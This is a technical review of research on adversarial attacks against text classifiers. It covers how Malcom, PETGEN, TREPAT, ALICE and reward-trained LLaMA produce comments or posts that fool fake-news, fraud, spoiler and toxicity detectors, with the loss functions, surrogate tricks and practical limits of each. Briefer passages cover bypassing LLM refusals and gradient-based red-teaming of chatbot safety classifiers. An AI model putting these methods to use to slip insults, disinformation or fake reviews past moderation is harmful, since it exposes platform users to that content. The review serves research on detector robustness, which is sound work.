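BERT-ATTACK scored zero on news articles because it tests the importance of each word before replacing any. Testing 709 words takes about 709 queries, so it ran out of queries before making its first replacement. When Przybyła and colleagues changed it to pick words at random, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. They also found that with 250 queries per text, a word-replacing editor designed for unlimited queries began to show its advantages. TREPAT's lead therefore applies to tight query limits, which are probably the realistic ones.

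Whole rewordings changed more verdicts than separate changes on every task, but on the short propaganda texts they preserved much less meaning, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.71. Przybyła and colleagues calculate a combined score by multiplying success by similarity in meaning and in spelling. A version of TREPAT scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier. Two linguists also compared TREPAT's edits with those of the best older editor. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. Their preferences on naturalness were mixed, with TREPAT's share ranging from 40% for fact-checking to 59% for hyperpartisan news.

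Six language models with between one and nine billion parameters gave similar results, so an attacker could run the attack on an ordinary computer. The instructions mattered slightly more than model size. Asking for informal language worked best on news and encyclopaedia text, while asking for formal language worked best on tweets.

The method has two practical limits. First, the beam search needs a numerical score after each query to rank the failed versions, but a platform normally shows a user only whether the post is up or down. Submitting one whole rewording after another would still work without a score. Second, the language models tended to replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which is a serious drawback for someone trying to get an insult past a filter. More recent models may behave differently, but an attacker has to check that the reworded text is still insulting.

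*Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats* (Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara, 2025) uses small language models more sparingly, to supply one synonym for each word that an explanation tool has marked as important. It tests the attack on hate speech, film reviews and conversations. Its measure multiplies the success rate by a penalty for the share of words changed, and the average was only 0.089. The penalty can at most halve the success rate, so the average success rate must have been between about 9% and 18%. The rate may be this low because the attack uses the one synonym it gets, without trying others to see which changes the classifier's score most.

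### What the editor starts from

All these programs search for texts similar to one they already have, so their success depends partly on the starting text. In filter evasion, the attacker cannot choose the starting text, because it is the message they want to post. Their chances depend on how far its score is above the threshold and on whether the important words have substitutes. "Father" has several, but a character's name may have none, which makes a spoiler that depends on the name hard to edit without losing what it reveals.

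In comment injection, the attacker can start from any text. Le and colleagues' editing attacks did best when they started from comments retrieved by CopyCat, with an 89% success rate, but some of that success came from retrieval. In the white-box test on GossipCop, the retrieved comments succeeded about half the time without editing, and editing raised this to between 75% and 93%. Starting from the article's title or a comment already under it doesn't give the attacker this advantage.

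The three starting points also leave different traces. An edited title reads like a headline pasted into the comments. An edited copy of an existing comment appears on the same page as the original, so readers can see both. The original of a retrieved comment is under another article, hidden from readers, but software can still find it. For example, changing "gave" to "got" in "her dad gave her a great smile" alters three of the 30 characters, or 10%. Richard and colleagues' test for copied tweets allowed differences of up to 31%, so it would have matched the two versions.

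A good starting text is also not always available. On breaking news, the attacker may have to choose between the title and a generic comment. *PETGEN* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2021) describes a harder case, in which a classifier judges an account by its whole history of posts. The paper notes that Twitter did not let users edit posted tweets, so the attacker couldn't alter the ones that gave the account away. The attacker could post an edited copy of an old tweet, but an account that keeps repeating itself may look more suspicious, and He and colleagues wrote new posts instead.

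Le and colleagues dismissed writing the first comment by hand as too much work. A language model can now write it in seconds, and an editor can then adjust it until the detector's output changes. But a fluent comment on the right topic won't necessarily affect that output, so it might still need more editing than a retrieved comment that has the right label.

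## Training a generator against the classifier it must fool

An attacker can train a language model against a detector to write comments that shift the detector's score. The model writes a comment, the detector scores the article with that comment under it, and training adjusts the model so that later comments shift the score further. Le and colleagues used this method to build Malcom, which attacks fake-news detectors, and He and colleagues used it to build PETGEN, which attacks classifiers that judge whole accounts.

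Almost all the effort in Malcom goes into training the generator. Once trained, the generator can write a comment for any new article without querying a detector, whereas an editing attack has to search again for every new text. In white-box tests, Malcom's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Learning to write comments

Malcom first trains its generator to write comments. The generator produces each comment word by word from the article *x* and random numbers *z*, and the comment's probability is the product of its word probabilities. If the generator assigns the four words of "Has anyone confirmed this" probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.4, the comment's probability is 0.00004.

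Training starts by making real comments more probable. The likelihood loss adds up the negative logarithms of the word probabilities over all the comments in the training data:

*L*<sub>lik</sub> = −∑<sub>i</sub> ∑<sub>t</sub> log *p*(*c*<sub>i,t</sub> | *c*<sub>i,1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>i,t−1</sub>; *x*<sub>i</sub>; *z*),

where *c*<sub>i,t</sub> is word *t* of comment *i*. The example comment contributes 10.1 to this loss. If training doubles the probability of "confirmed" to 0.1, the contribution falls to 9.4.

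During this stage, the generator always predicts the next word from the real preceding words in the training text, even where its own predictions would have differed. This method, called teacher forcing, makes training fast and stable, but it doesn't train the generator to continue its own output, including any mistakes.

Le and colleagues trained on 90% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They removed links, hashtags and user mentions, and kept only English comments of 5 to 20 words, so Malcom learned to write short comments.

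The generator's design comes largely from *RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019). An ordinary recurrent network compresses all the text it has processed into a single list of numbers. *RelGAN* instead uses a relational memory, which keeps several such lists and compares them with one another and with each new word. Nie and colleagues suspected that earlier generators were too weak for adversarial training, because the network trained to distinguish their output from real text could do so after only a few rounds.

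After likelihood training, the generator writes roughly what commenters write. Nothing so far has taught it which comments move a detector.

### Realism and relevance

A generator trained only on the detector's score soon writes badly. Le and colleagues found that theirs ended up repeating a few words, so they added a style module with two more losses, one for realism and one for relevance.

To make its comments realistic, Malcom uses a discriminator, a second network that scores how real a comment looks. The generator and discriminator take turns training. The discriminator learns to score real comments above generated ones, while the generator learns to write comments that score above real ones. This is the basic scheme of a generative adversarial network (GAN).

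Malcom's version follows Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*. A standard discriminator estimates the probability that a single sample is real. Once the generator has become good, that discriminator may rate everything as real, even though half the samples it receives are generated. The relativistic version compares a real sample *r* with a generated one *g* and estimates the probability that *r* is the more realistic. With *D* for the realism score and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two losses are

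*L*<sub>D</sub> = −E[log σ(*D*(*r*) − *D*(*g*))] and *L*<sub>real</sub> = −E[log σ(*D*(*g*) − *D*(*r*))].

The first trains the discriminator and the second the generator. If a real comment scores 2 and a generated one −1, the generator's loss is 3.05. If the generated comment improves to 1, the loss falls to 1.31. (Le and colleagues print the two differences the other way round, which works only if *D* measures how fake a comment looks.)

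The discriminator scores a comment without seeing the article, so it can't penalise a realistic comment about the wrong subject. To keep comments relevant, Malcom therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections are, in this case the articles' titles and the generated comments. Le and colleagues chose titles over full articles partly because titles are shorter, and partly because earlier studies found that people respond more to headlines than to the text below them.

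Let *t* and *t*′ be two titles and *c* and *c*′ two generated comments, all picked at random, and let *k* be a similarity that is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = E[*k*(*t*, *t*′)] + E[*k*(*c*, *c*′)] − 2E[*k*(*t*, *c*)].

Suppose that half the titles are about libraries and half are about buses, and that *k* is 1 for two texts on the same subject and 0 otherwise. If the comments are split evenly between the two subjects as well, the three averages are all 0.5 and the MMD is 0. If every comment is about buses, the second average rises to 1 and the MMD is about 0.71. The loss therefore discourages a generator from writing about only one subject.

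But an MMD of 0 doesn't ensure that each comment suits its own article. If the comments on library articles were swapped with those on bus articles, both collections would be unchanged and the MMD would still be 0. (The formula in Le and colleagues' paper could also mean that the last term pairs each comment with its own title, which would penalise the swap.) A generator could also reach an MMD of 0 by writing headlines, and only the other losses keep it writing comments.

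### The attack loss

The last loss comes from a detector the attacker holds, either the target itself or a surrogate. Le and colleagues used a surrogate recurrent network that read the comments in order and combined the result with a summary of the article.

The attacker picks a target label *L*\*, which is 1 for "fake" and 0 for "real". For each training article, the generator writes a comment *c*<sub>i</sub>, the detector scores the article with that comment added, and the loss is

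*L*<sub>att</sub> = −(1/*N*) ∑<sub>i</sub> [*L*\* log *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>i</sub> ∪ {*c*<sub>i</sub>}) + (1 − *L*\*) log(1 − *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *C*<sub>i</sub> ∪ {*c*<sub>i</sub>}))],

where *f* is the detector's probability that the article is fake and *N* is the number of articles. Only one of the two terms counts for a given target. For "fake", the loss for one article is −log *f*. The accurate story about the library's Sunday opening scores 0.30, which gives a loss of 1.20. A comment that raises the score to 0.56 changes the verdict and lowers the loss to 0.58.

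Training continues to favour higher-scoring comments after the classifier's decision has changed, because the loss keeps falling past the threshold. Raising the score from 0.56 to 0.95 reduces the loss by another 0.53. The extra margin may help if the real target differs slightly from the surrogate, but pursuing it can also make the writing worse.

Because the target label is fixed during training, an attacker who wants to make some articles look fake and others look real has to train two generators.

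### Why choosing a word blocks the gradient

Reducing the attack loss requires its gradient, which measures how the loss changes with a small change in each of the generator's parameters. The training procedure calculates the gradient backwards, from the detector's score through the comment to the generator. The calculation fails at the comment because the comment consists of whole words, which can't change by small amounts.

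Suppose the generator has written "Has anyone" and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "confirmed", 0.3 to "seen" and 0.2 to "read" as the next word. It samples from these probabilities and gets "seen". If a small change in the parameters moves the probabilities to 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20, the same random draw will almost certainly still give "seen", so the comment and the detector's score won't change. As Nie and colleagues explain, the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the generator learns nothing from the detector.

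Malcom gets around this with a method from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016). The first of its two steps is a different way to draw a word at random. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each word's probability, then chooses the word with the largest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing each word is exactly its original probability. A computer can generate each number by drawing *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log *u*).

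In the second step, the method replaces "choose the largest" with a softmax, which gives every word a share. For word *i* with probability *π*<sub>i</sub> and random number *g*<sub>i</sub>, the share is

*y*<sub>i</sub> = exp((log *π*<sub>i</sub> + *g*<sub>i</sub>)/*τ*) / ∑<sub>j</sub> exp((log *π*<sub>j</sub> + *g*<sub>j</sub>)/*τ*).

Here *τ* is the temperature, unrelated to the removal threshold for which the same letter stood earlier. Suppose the random numbers for the three words are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.2. The totals are then −0.59 for "confirmed", −0.20 for "seen" and −1.81 for "read". "Seen" wins although it wasn't the most probable word. The shares depend on the temperature:

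| Temperature | "confirmed" | "seen" | "read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary choice of one word | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A detector first turns each word into a list of numbers. During training, it receives a blend of several words' lists instead of the list for a single word, for example 36% of "confirmed", 53% of "seen" and 11% of "read". If the words' probabilities shift to 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20, the share of "seen" at temperature 1 drops from 0.532 to 0.520. This small change in the blend slightly changes the detector's score, so the gradient is no longer zero.

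A high temperature gives smooth gradients, but the detector's input is a mixture of words that no commenter could post. The generator might learn blends that fool the detector but stop working when they are converted to real words. A low temperature brings the blend close to a single word but makes the gradients erratic. Nie and colleagues note that the gradients' variance grows with the square of 1/*τ*, so lowering the temperature *τ* from 1 to 0.1 makes the variance 100 times larger.

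The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. In one of Nie and colleagues' settings, it starts at 1, reaches 0.1 halfway through and ends at 0.01. They found that lowering it further made the generated text more varied but of lower quality, and Le and colleagues also use the temperature to trade variety against quality. Jang and colleagues describe a variant in which the next network receives the single chosen word, while the gradient calculation still uses the shares.

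Whichever variant attackers use, they need a classifier they run themselves. A public service that accepts text and returns a score can't take a weighted mix of words as input, and it doesn't return gradients. An older family of methods needs only the score. The generator writes whole comments, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Most text GANs before Nie and colleagues' worked this way. Jang and colleagues point out that these methods' gradient estimates are very noisy, so training is slow, and an attacker using them on a live service would have to send it a great many comments.

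### The training loop and the choice of comment

Malcom's training runs as follows.

1. Train the generator on real comments with the likelihood loss.
2. Train the surrogate detector on articles with known labels.
3. Take a batch of articles and train the discriminator and the generator against each other.
4. Train the generator on the relevance loss.
5. Train the generator on the attack loss, then return to step 3 until the losses stop improving.

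Le and colleagues write the generator's overall objective as a sum in which every loss has the same weight:

*L*<sub>lik</sub> + *L*<sub>real</sub> + *L*<sub>rel</sub> + *L*<sub>att</sub>,

where *L*<sub>rel</sub> is the MMD. Equal weights don't give the losses equal influence, which depends on the size of their gradients. The formula also differs from the published algorithm, which uses the likelihood loss only in step 1. If the algorithm is accurate, only the discriminator holds the generator to normal comment style once the attack begins.

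When the attacker wants a comment for a new article, the generator writes several, each from a different *z*, and the attacker keeps the one most relevant to the article's title. Le and colleagues measure relevance using a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics, such as 80% public services, 10% transport and 10% film. They compare the mixtures of title and comment by the cosine of the angle between them. A comment with the mixture 70, 20 and 10 would score 0.99 against that title, and one with 10, 80 and 10 would score 0.26. (Their printed formula subtracts the similarity from 1, which would favour the least relevant comment, so they presumably meant a distance.)

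Unlike the MMD, this step compares each comment with its own article. It works only if at least one draft is on topic, and it doesn't take the detector into account, so it may discard the draft that would have changed the detector's score most. An attacker with a surrogate could first discard the drafts that don't change the surrogate's classification, then choose the most relevant of the rest.

For a headline about why Hollywood won't cast Renée Zellweger any more, Malcom generated the comment "why do we need to ruin this season". The comment is fluent and about entertainment, but it has little to do with the headline.

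Malcom doesn't retrieve or edit an existing comment during an attack, but it was trained on other people's comments, including about nine tenths of those in GossipCop. Training the surrogate also required labelled articles. A retrieval attacker needs much the same data but has to keep searching it, while Malcom's attacker could delete it after training. Le and colleagues don't report how many of Malcom's comments are copies from its training data.

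### PETGEN writes an account's next post

A reviewer who praises ten restaurants in similar words may be a fraud, even if every review looks harmless. PETGEN attacks classifiers that look for such patterns in an account's history, and it does so by writing the account's next post. If *P* is the sequence of past posts, *p* the new one and *y* the account's true label (1 for malicious, 0 for benign), the attack succeeds when

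*f*(*P*, *p*) = 1 − *y*,

where *f* is the classifier's verdict.

The new post needs a topic, such as a particular restaurant, and should be consistent with the account's earlier posts on similar topics. PETGEN therefore takes as input the past posts, a context for each of them, and the context of the post it has to write. On Yelp, He and colleagues used other people's reviews of the same restaurant as the context. On Wikipedia, where each edit counts as a post, they used the opening paragraph of the edited page.

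PETGEN turns every past post into a list of numbers *e*<sub>t</sub>. It also measures how similar the context of each post is to the new context, using a topic model like Malcom's, and gets a score *a*<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1. It then combines the posts into a summary *s* that gives more weight to those with similar contexts:

*s* = ∑<sub>t</sub> *w*<sub>t</sub>*e*<sub>t</sub>, with *w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*a*<sub>t</sub>) / ∑<sub>j</sub> exp(*a*<sub>j</sub>).

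This is a form of attention. The generator adds *s* to its input at every word, so the history can influence the whole post.

Any one post has fairly little influence. Since *a*<sub>t</sub> lies between 0 and 1, the most relevant post can weigh at most 2.7 times as much as the least relevant. If an account has 20 posts, one about an identical restaurant and 19 about completely unrelated ones, the relevant post gets 12.5% of the weight, compared with 5% if all counted equally. The unrelated posts together get the other 87.5%.

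Training again begins with the likelihood loss. He and colleagues hide each account's most recent post and train the generator to predict it from the earlier ones. They then fine-tune it on four tasks in turn:

- **Style.** A relativistic discriminator compares the generated post with the account's real ones.
- **Attack.** A frozen copy of the classifier, or of a surrogate, scores the account with the new post added, and the gradient passes back through Gumbel-softmax.
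- **Target context.** An MMD loss brings the generated posts closer to the contexts they are for.
- **Recent posts.** Another MMD loss brings them closer to each account's latest three posts.

The fine-tuning does little to tie a post to its author, although He and colleagues describe the result as personalised. Both MMD losses compare averages over all accounts, so they would stay the same if two accounts swapped their generated posts. The discriminator scores one post at a time with no information about its author, so it can push the generator towards how reviewers write in general but can do little to match a particular reviewer's style. Any personalisation probably comes from the summary *s* and from the first stage, in which the generator learned to predict each account's next post.

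PETGEN uses old posts at the time of the attack, but it still counts as generation because it writes a new text from a numerical summary of those posts instead of copying one and changing a few words.

### How well PETGEN worked

He and colleagues tested it on 3,940 Yelp reviewers and 794 Wikipedia editors, about half of each group malicious. Wikipedia's administrators had identified the vandals. The Yelp labels came from Yelp's filtering software, so a "fraudulent" reviewer in that dataset is one whom another classifier had flagged.

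The attacks by He and colleagues targeted two classifiers, HRNN and one component of Facebook's TIES model. HRNN, a hierarchical recurrent network, turns each post into a list of numbers and then processes those lists in order. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that each attack changed by adding one post. CopyCat here reposts one of the account's own earlier posts, chosen at random from those with a similar context. The three editing attacks start from the same post.

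| Attack | HRNN, Wikipedia | HRNN, Yelp | TIES, Wikipedia | TIES, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat | 21.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 11.5% |
| HotFlip | 21.2% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 10.3% |
| Universal trigger | 24.5% | 7.8% | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| TextBugger | 21.4% | 8.3% | 16.3% | 11.0% |
| Malcom | 25.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% |
| PETGEN | 27.0% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Malcom, black-box | 20.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 15.4% |
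| PETGEN, black-box | 24.0% | 22.3% | 33.0% | 19.7% |

PETGEN had the highest rate in every column, though some of its leads were small. Against HRNN on Wikipedia, it beat Malcom by 1.5 points, or at most 12 of the 794 editors. On Yelp, both generators did much better than retrieval or editing.

The Wikipedia results give little evidence of whether training against the classifier helps. In tests by He and colleagues, a plain version of the generator, without any of PETGEN's additions, changed 26.5% of the verdicts on Wikipedia. The complete system changed 27.0% for HRNN and 24.0% for TIES. Almost any new post, even a repost, seems able to change these classifiers' verdicts. On Yelp, by contrast, the attack task made a large difference. The plain generator changed 11.7% of verdicts, and adding only the attack task raised this to 29.5% for HRNN and 45.3% for TIES. The complete system changed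 21.2% and 35.8%, so the tasks that improve the text lowered the rate by about eight to ten percentage points.

The classifiers were weak even before the attack. He and colleagues report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malicious accounts that the classifier catches. HRNN scored 0.601 on Wikipedia and 0.636 on Yelp, and TIES scored 0.617 and 0.686. If F1 refers to the malicious accounts, as it normally does, labelling every account malicious would have scored 0.667 on Wikipedia and 0.656 on Yelp, so only TIES on Yelp did better, and only slightly. PETGEN's largest effect was to lower that score to 0.501.

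He and colleagues also count label changes in both directions toward the success rate and don't report them separately. Changing an account's label from malicious to benign helps its owner, but the reverse isn't useful to an attacker, who can't post from somebody else's account and wouldn't want their own flagged.

The black-box tests used an HRNN surrogate trained to imitate the target's verdicts. When the target was also an HRNN, the surrogate shared its architecture, which may be why PETGEN lost so little effectiveness there. The result for TIES on Wikipedia is odd. The black-box attack changed 33.0% of correct verdicts, against 24.0% for the white-box attack, yet it lowered F1 less, to 0.578 instead of 0.478. One possible reason is that the new posts also corrected some verdicts that were initially wrong, which would offset part of the loss in F1 but not count in the success rate.

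He and colleagues used the three latest posts in the recent-posts task because that number gave the best results. With only the latest post, PETGEN's rate against TIES on Yelp was 23.6%, not far above Malcom's 21.8%. The 35.8% is probably somewhat too high, since they appear to have chosen the number of posts using the same results they report.

#### Text quality and human ratings

He and colleagues measured text quality mainly by BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in a generated text also occur in real ones. PETGEN scored between 0.85 and 0.90, and Malcom between 0.85 and 0.91. CopyCat's posts, which people wrote, scored about 0.81 on Yelp and only about 0.4 on Wikipedia. BLEU evidently rewards common phrases, since real posts scored so far below generated ones, and the higher scores don't show that the generated posts read better.

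PETGEN's posts were also closer in topic to the account's recent posts. On Yelp with HRNN as the target, the average similarity was 0.401, compared with 0.349 for Malcom and 0.302 for CopyCat. According to the paper's text, PETGEN was ahead on every quality measure, but the paper's figures contain two exceptions on Wikipedia. Malcom had the higher BLEU score in the HRNN test, and its posts were slightly closer to the target context in the TIES test.

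Two people then compared 50 pairs of posts, each with one post by PETGEN and one by Malcom, and marked which was more realistic. They rated the posts equal in 40 of their 100 judgements and favoured PETGEN in 35 of the other 60 (58.33%). Tossing a fair coin 60 times would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't establish that readers prefer PETGEN's posts. The test also included no real posts for comparison.

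A fake reviewer's next review has to fool the classifier and also praise or criticise the restaurant, as the client wants. None of PETGEN's losses covers tone. When He and colleagues checked its Yelp reviews using software that rates the tone of a text, 70.8% had the same tone as the real review they replaced. The rest would be useless to the client, even if they got past the classifier.

### Facebook's TIES and a weaker result in 2025

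These tests don't show that PETGEN could have fooled Facebook. *TIES* (Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner, 2020) describes a model that reads sequences of interactions, such as friend requests, likes, blocks and comments, many of which come from other people. The model combines them with information from a graph of billions of accounts, posts, groups and pages. Text is an optional input. Because He and colleagues had no such graph, they used only the part of TIES that processes sequences and trained it on the text of up to 20 posts per account. In Facebook's own test on misinformation, the sequences had 512 interactions. One well-written post would be a small part of such a record, and its author can't write other people's reactions to it.

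*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025), a later paper by the same team on making account classifiers more robust, reports a much smaller effect for PETGEN. It used Yelp and Wikipedia datasets of the same size as before and again attacked TIES. On Yelp, PETGEN lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.683 to 0.661, a fall of 0.022, compared with 0.185 in the 2021 white-box test and 0.132 in the black-box test. The cause is unclear because the classifier's training settings differed and the later paper doesn't specify how much access the attacker had. Still, such a large difference on the same kind of data suggests that PETGEN's effect may depend a good deal on the particular classifier it attacks.

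The same paper compared PETGEN with LLaMA, a general-purpose language model not trained against these classifiers. Each model generated one new post per account. The table shows the F1 scores of the three classifiers that had no special defence. F-BERT is a classifier built on BERT.

| Classifier and dataset | No attack | After PETGEN | After LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRNN, Wikipedia | 0.658 | 0.605 | 0.628 |
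| TIES, Wikipedia | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 |
| F-BERT, Wikipedia | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.570 |
| HRNN, Yelp | 0.675 | 0.641 | 0.628 |
| TIES, Yelp | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| F-BERT, Yelp | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.571 |

LLaMA's posts lowered F1 more than PETGEN's in five of the six cases, although most of the differences were small. On average, F1 fell by 0.035 after PETGEN's posts and 0.038 after LLaMA's. Training a generator against the classifier gave no visible advantage here over asking an existing model for a post.

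### Do attackers still train generators this way?

Malcom and PETGEN both predate language models that can write a convincing comment on request. Their small networks had to learn English from the comments in one dataset, and much of their design serves to limit how much the attack loss degrades the writing. A modern language model already writes fluently, so an attacker no longer needs a discriminator to keep the text fluent.

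Most later attacks on detectors that use comments as input don't train a generator. Tong and colleagues cite Malcom as an earlier attack of the same kind, but they prompted three existing models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to write their malicious comments. They used several models so that the comments wouldn't all share one model's style.

*SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on rumour detectors that read a post with its tree of replies. A language model writes a reply, and if the reply is too similar to the original post, the attacker revises the instructions and tries again. Malcom's relevance loss, by contrast, pushes comments towards the article's subject. The attacker places the replies under the messages with the most connections and stops as soon as the detector no longer labels the post a rumour. The attack does not use the detector's gradients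 to write the replies.

The gradient method is still used to test chatbots. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) does this with Gumbel-softmax and a frozen safety classifier, and one version fine-tunes a pretrained language model.

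## Using a pretrained language model to write the attack

A pretrained language model, such as GPT-3 or LLaMA, has learned from a huge collection of text and can already write a fluent comment on an article. An attacker who uses one in place of Malcom or PETGEN still needs a way to push the text towards the wanted verdict, which those two systems do with their attack losses.

Researchers have steered pretrained models by using the classifier's scores to choose each word, by fine-tuning with a reward, and by giving instructions in a prompt. Choosing each word this way requires scores for thousands of unfinished sentences, while fine-tuning with a reward requires a score for each finished text the model writes in training. Instructions alone require no scores.

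Pretrained models also present a new obstacle, since developers train many of them to refuse harmful requests. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent six models 11,016 requests for text about social groups, half of them for negative text. The models refused 3,178 requests (29%), even though the researchers had bypassed the safeguards for two thirds of the total. Refusals matter mainly for filter evasion, where the text itself has to be harmful. In comment injection, the attacker may need only a comment such as "Has anyone confirmed this?", which a model has little reason to refuse to write.

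### The classifier's score at each choice of word

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) used GPT-3 to write training data for toxicity classifiers, which tend to flag harmless mentions of minorities and miss insults that contain no rude words. Each prompt listed five example sentences about a group, and GPT-3 added a sixth, which was usually hostile if the examples were hostile and neutral if they were neutral. The resulting dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half intended to be toxic and half intended to be harmless.

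For 14,174 of the statements, or about 5%, they added a method called ALICE, which brings a classifier into the choice of each word. ALICE gives a possible next word *w* the score

*λ*<sub>L</sub> log *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*w* | text so far) + *λ*<sub>C</sub> log *p*<sub>CLF</sub>(text so far + *w*).

Here *p*<sub>LM</sub> is the language model's probability for the word, and *p*<sub>CLF</sub> is the classifier's probability for the label the attacker wants after the word is added. Hartvigsen and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. ALICE uses a beam search that keeps the ten best unfinished sentences at each step.

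Suppose an attacker on the film forum uses this method to write a spoiler, and the text so far is "The ferryman is her". With equal weights, ALICE's score ranks words in the same order as the product of the language model's probability and the classifier's. The language model's figures are invented, and the classifier's follow from the removal scores in the earlier editing example.

| Next word | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of "allowed" | Product |
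|---|---|---|---|
| "brother" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| "father" | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| "dad" | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| "parent" | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.005 |

A beam of ten would keep all four for now, but "brother" ranks first, and it reveals the wrong ending. "Parent" would have passed the filter and revealed the secret, but it ranks last because people rarely write it there. The formula doesn't measure whether the sentence still does what the attacker wants. Only the examples in the prompt steer it towards a harmful meaning, while the classifier steers it away from one.

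Hartvigsen and colleagues' results show the same conflict. They generated two statements from each of 125 prompts, one with ALICE and one by ordinary sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. The target was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive language. HateBERT had also supplied ALICE's scores. It misclassified 33 of ALICE's statements (26.4%) and 21 of the others (16.8%). But of the 62 prompts meant to produce toxic text, only 25 did so with ALICE, compared with 42 without it. Average toxicity, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.97 with ALICE and 3.75 without it.

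The attack looks more effective in a larger sample of 8,960 statements, where 59% of ALICE's toxic statements fooled HateBERT, compared with 27% of those from ordinary sampling. ALICE also turned slightly more of the toxic prompts into toxic statements (67% against 58%), whereas it turned fewer in the smaller test. But the two sets of statements in the larger sample came from different prompts, so the smaller test is better evidence of how steering changes the output for a given prompt, even with only 62 cases.

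ALICE's statements were also much more predictable to another language model. Their average perplexity was 23.5, against 105.3 for ordinary sampling, and lower perplexity means more predictable text. Much of this difference probably comes from the beam search, which looks for likely sentences, whereas ordinary sampling picks words partly at random. The lower perplexity therefore doesn't show that steering by a classifier improves the writing.

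The method needs many scores. OpenAI's service gave access to only the 100 most likely next words or word pieces, and Hartvigsen and colleagues limited each statement to 30 words or word pieces. If ALICE scores every candidate for each of the ten unfinished sentences, one statement needs up to about 30,000 scores. No platform would allow a user that many attempts, so the attacker needs a surrogate.

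The ToxiGen dataset has stayed in use longer than the method. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used it as one of the test sets for their editing attack, and other researchers have trained classifiers on it.

### A reward for text that the classifier misses

An attacker can change the language model so that it writes evasive text by default, instead of steering each sentence separately. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) did this in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, where the model replied to provocative messages from BAD, a collection of conversations in which people tried to get chatbots to say something offensive.

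Wen and colleagues first used only instructions, asking GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, for replies that implied something toxic without using openly toxic words. Human annotators judged 57% of the replies toxic. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service each missed 96.7% of those toxic replies. The best of the five classifiers, a general language model called Davinci003 that was instructed to classify each reply, missed 58.5%.

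They then trained LLaMA-13B, a model whose parameters they could change, in three steps.

1. **Copying.** LLaMA learns to imitate GPT-3.5-turbo's replies.
2. **Learning a preference.** LLaMA writes several replies to each message, and GPT-3.5-turbo sorts them into implicitly toxic, openly toxic and harmless. A second copy of LLaMA, the reward model, learns to give the implicitly toxic replies higher scores than the rest.
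3. **Reinforcement learning.** LLaMA writes new replies, and training makes those with a high reward more probable.

The preference step compares replies in pairs. If *y*<sub>w</sub> is an implicitly toxic reply and *y*<sub>l</sub> one of another kind, the loss is

−log σ(*R*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *R*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)),

where *x* is the message and *R* the reward model's score. This has the same form as the relativistic loss in Malcom, with "more implicitly toxic" in place of "more realistic". The full reward in the last step is

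*R*(*x*, *y*) − *αP*(toxic | *x*, *y*) − *βD*<sub>KL</sub>(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>0</sub>).

The middle term penalises replies that an existing classifier recognises as toxic. Wen and colleagues used a small classifier trained on BAD. The last term measures how far the model *π* has moved from *π*<sub>0</sub>, a copy of its starting state, and discourages it from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. This training needs only the reward for each finished reply, so unlike Malcom's, it doesn't require a gradient from the classifier.

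The reward needs both *R* and *P*. Suppose the classifier gives an open insult a toxicity of 0.95, a veiled insult 0.30, and a polite reply 0.02. If the reward were just −*P*, the polite reply would get the highest reward. If *R* is 2 for the veiled insult and −1 for the other two, and *α* is 1, the rewards are 1.70 for the veiled insult, −1.02 for the polite reply, and −1.95 for the open insult.

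Wen and colleagues tested this by leaving out each part of the reward in turn. Their success rate is the share of replies the classifiers missed, among those that people judged toxic. An attacker would care about the share of all replies that were both judged toxic and missed. The last column gives this figure, calculated by multiplying the success rate by the share of replies judged toxic.

| Training | Judged toxic | Toxic replies missed, average of five classifiers | Toxic and missed, share of all replies |
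|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 54.0% | 76.7% | 41% |
| Reward without the classifier | 54.6% | 81.8% | 45% |
| Reward without the reward model | 20.9% | 86.3% | 18% |
| Full reward | 58.8% | 86.6% | 51% |

Training against the classifier without the reward model produced mostly harmless replies (four fifths of the total) and gave the attacker less than half as many usable texts as plain copying. The success rate alone does not reflect this, because it was almost as high as the full method's.

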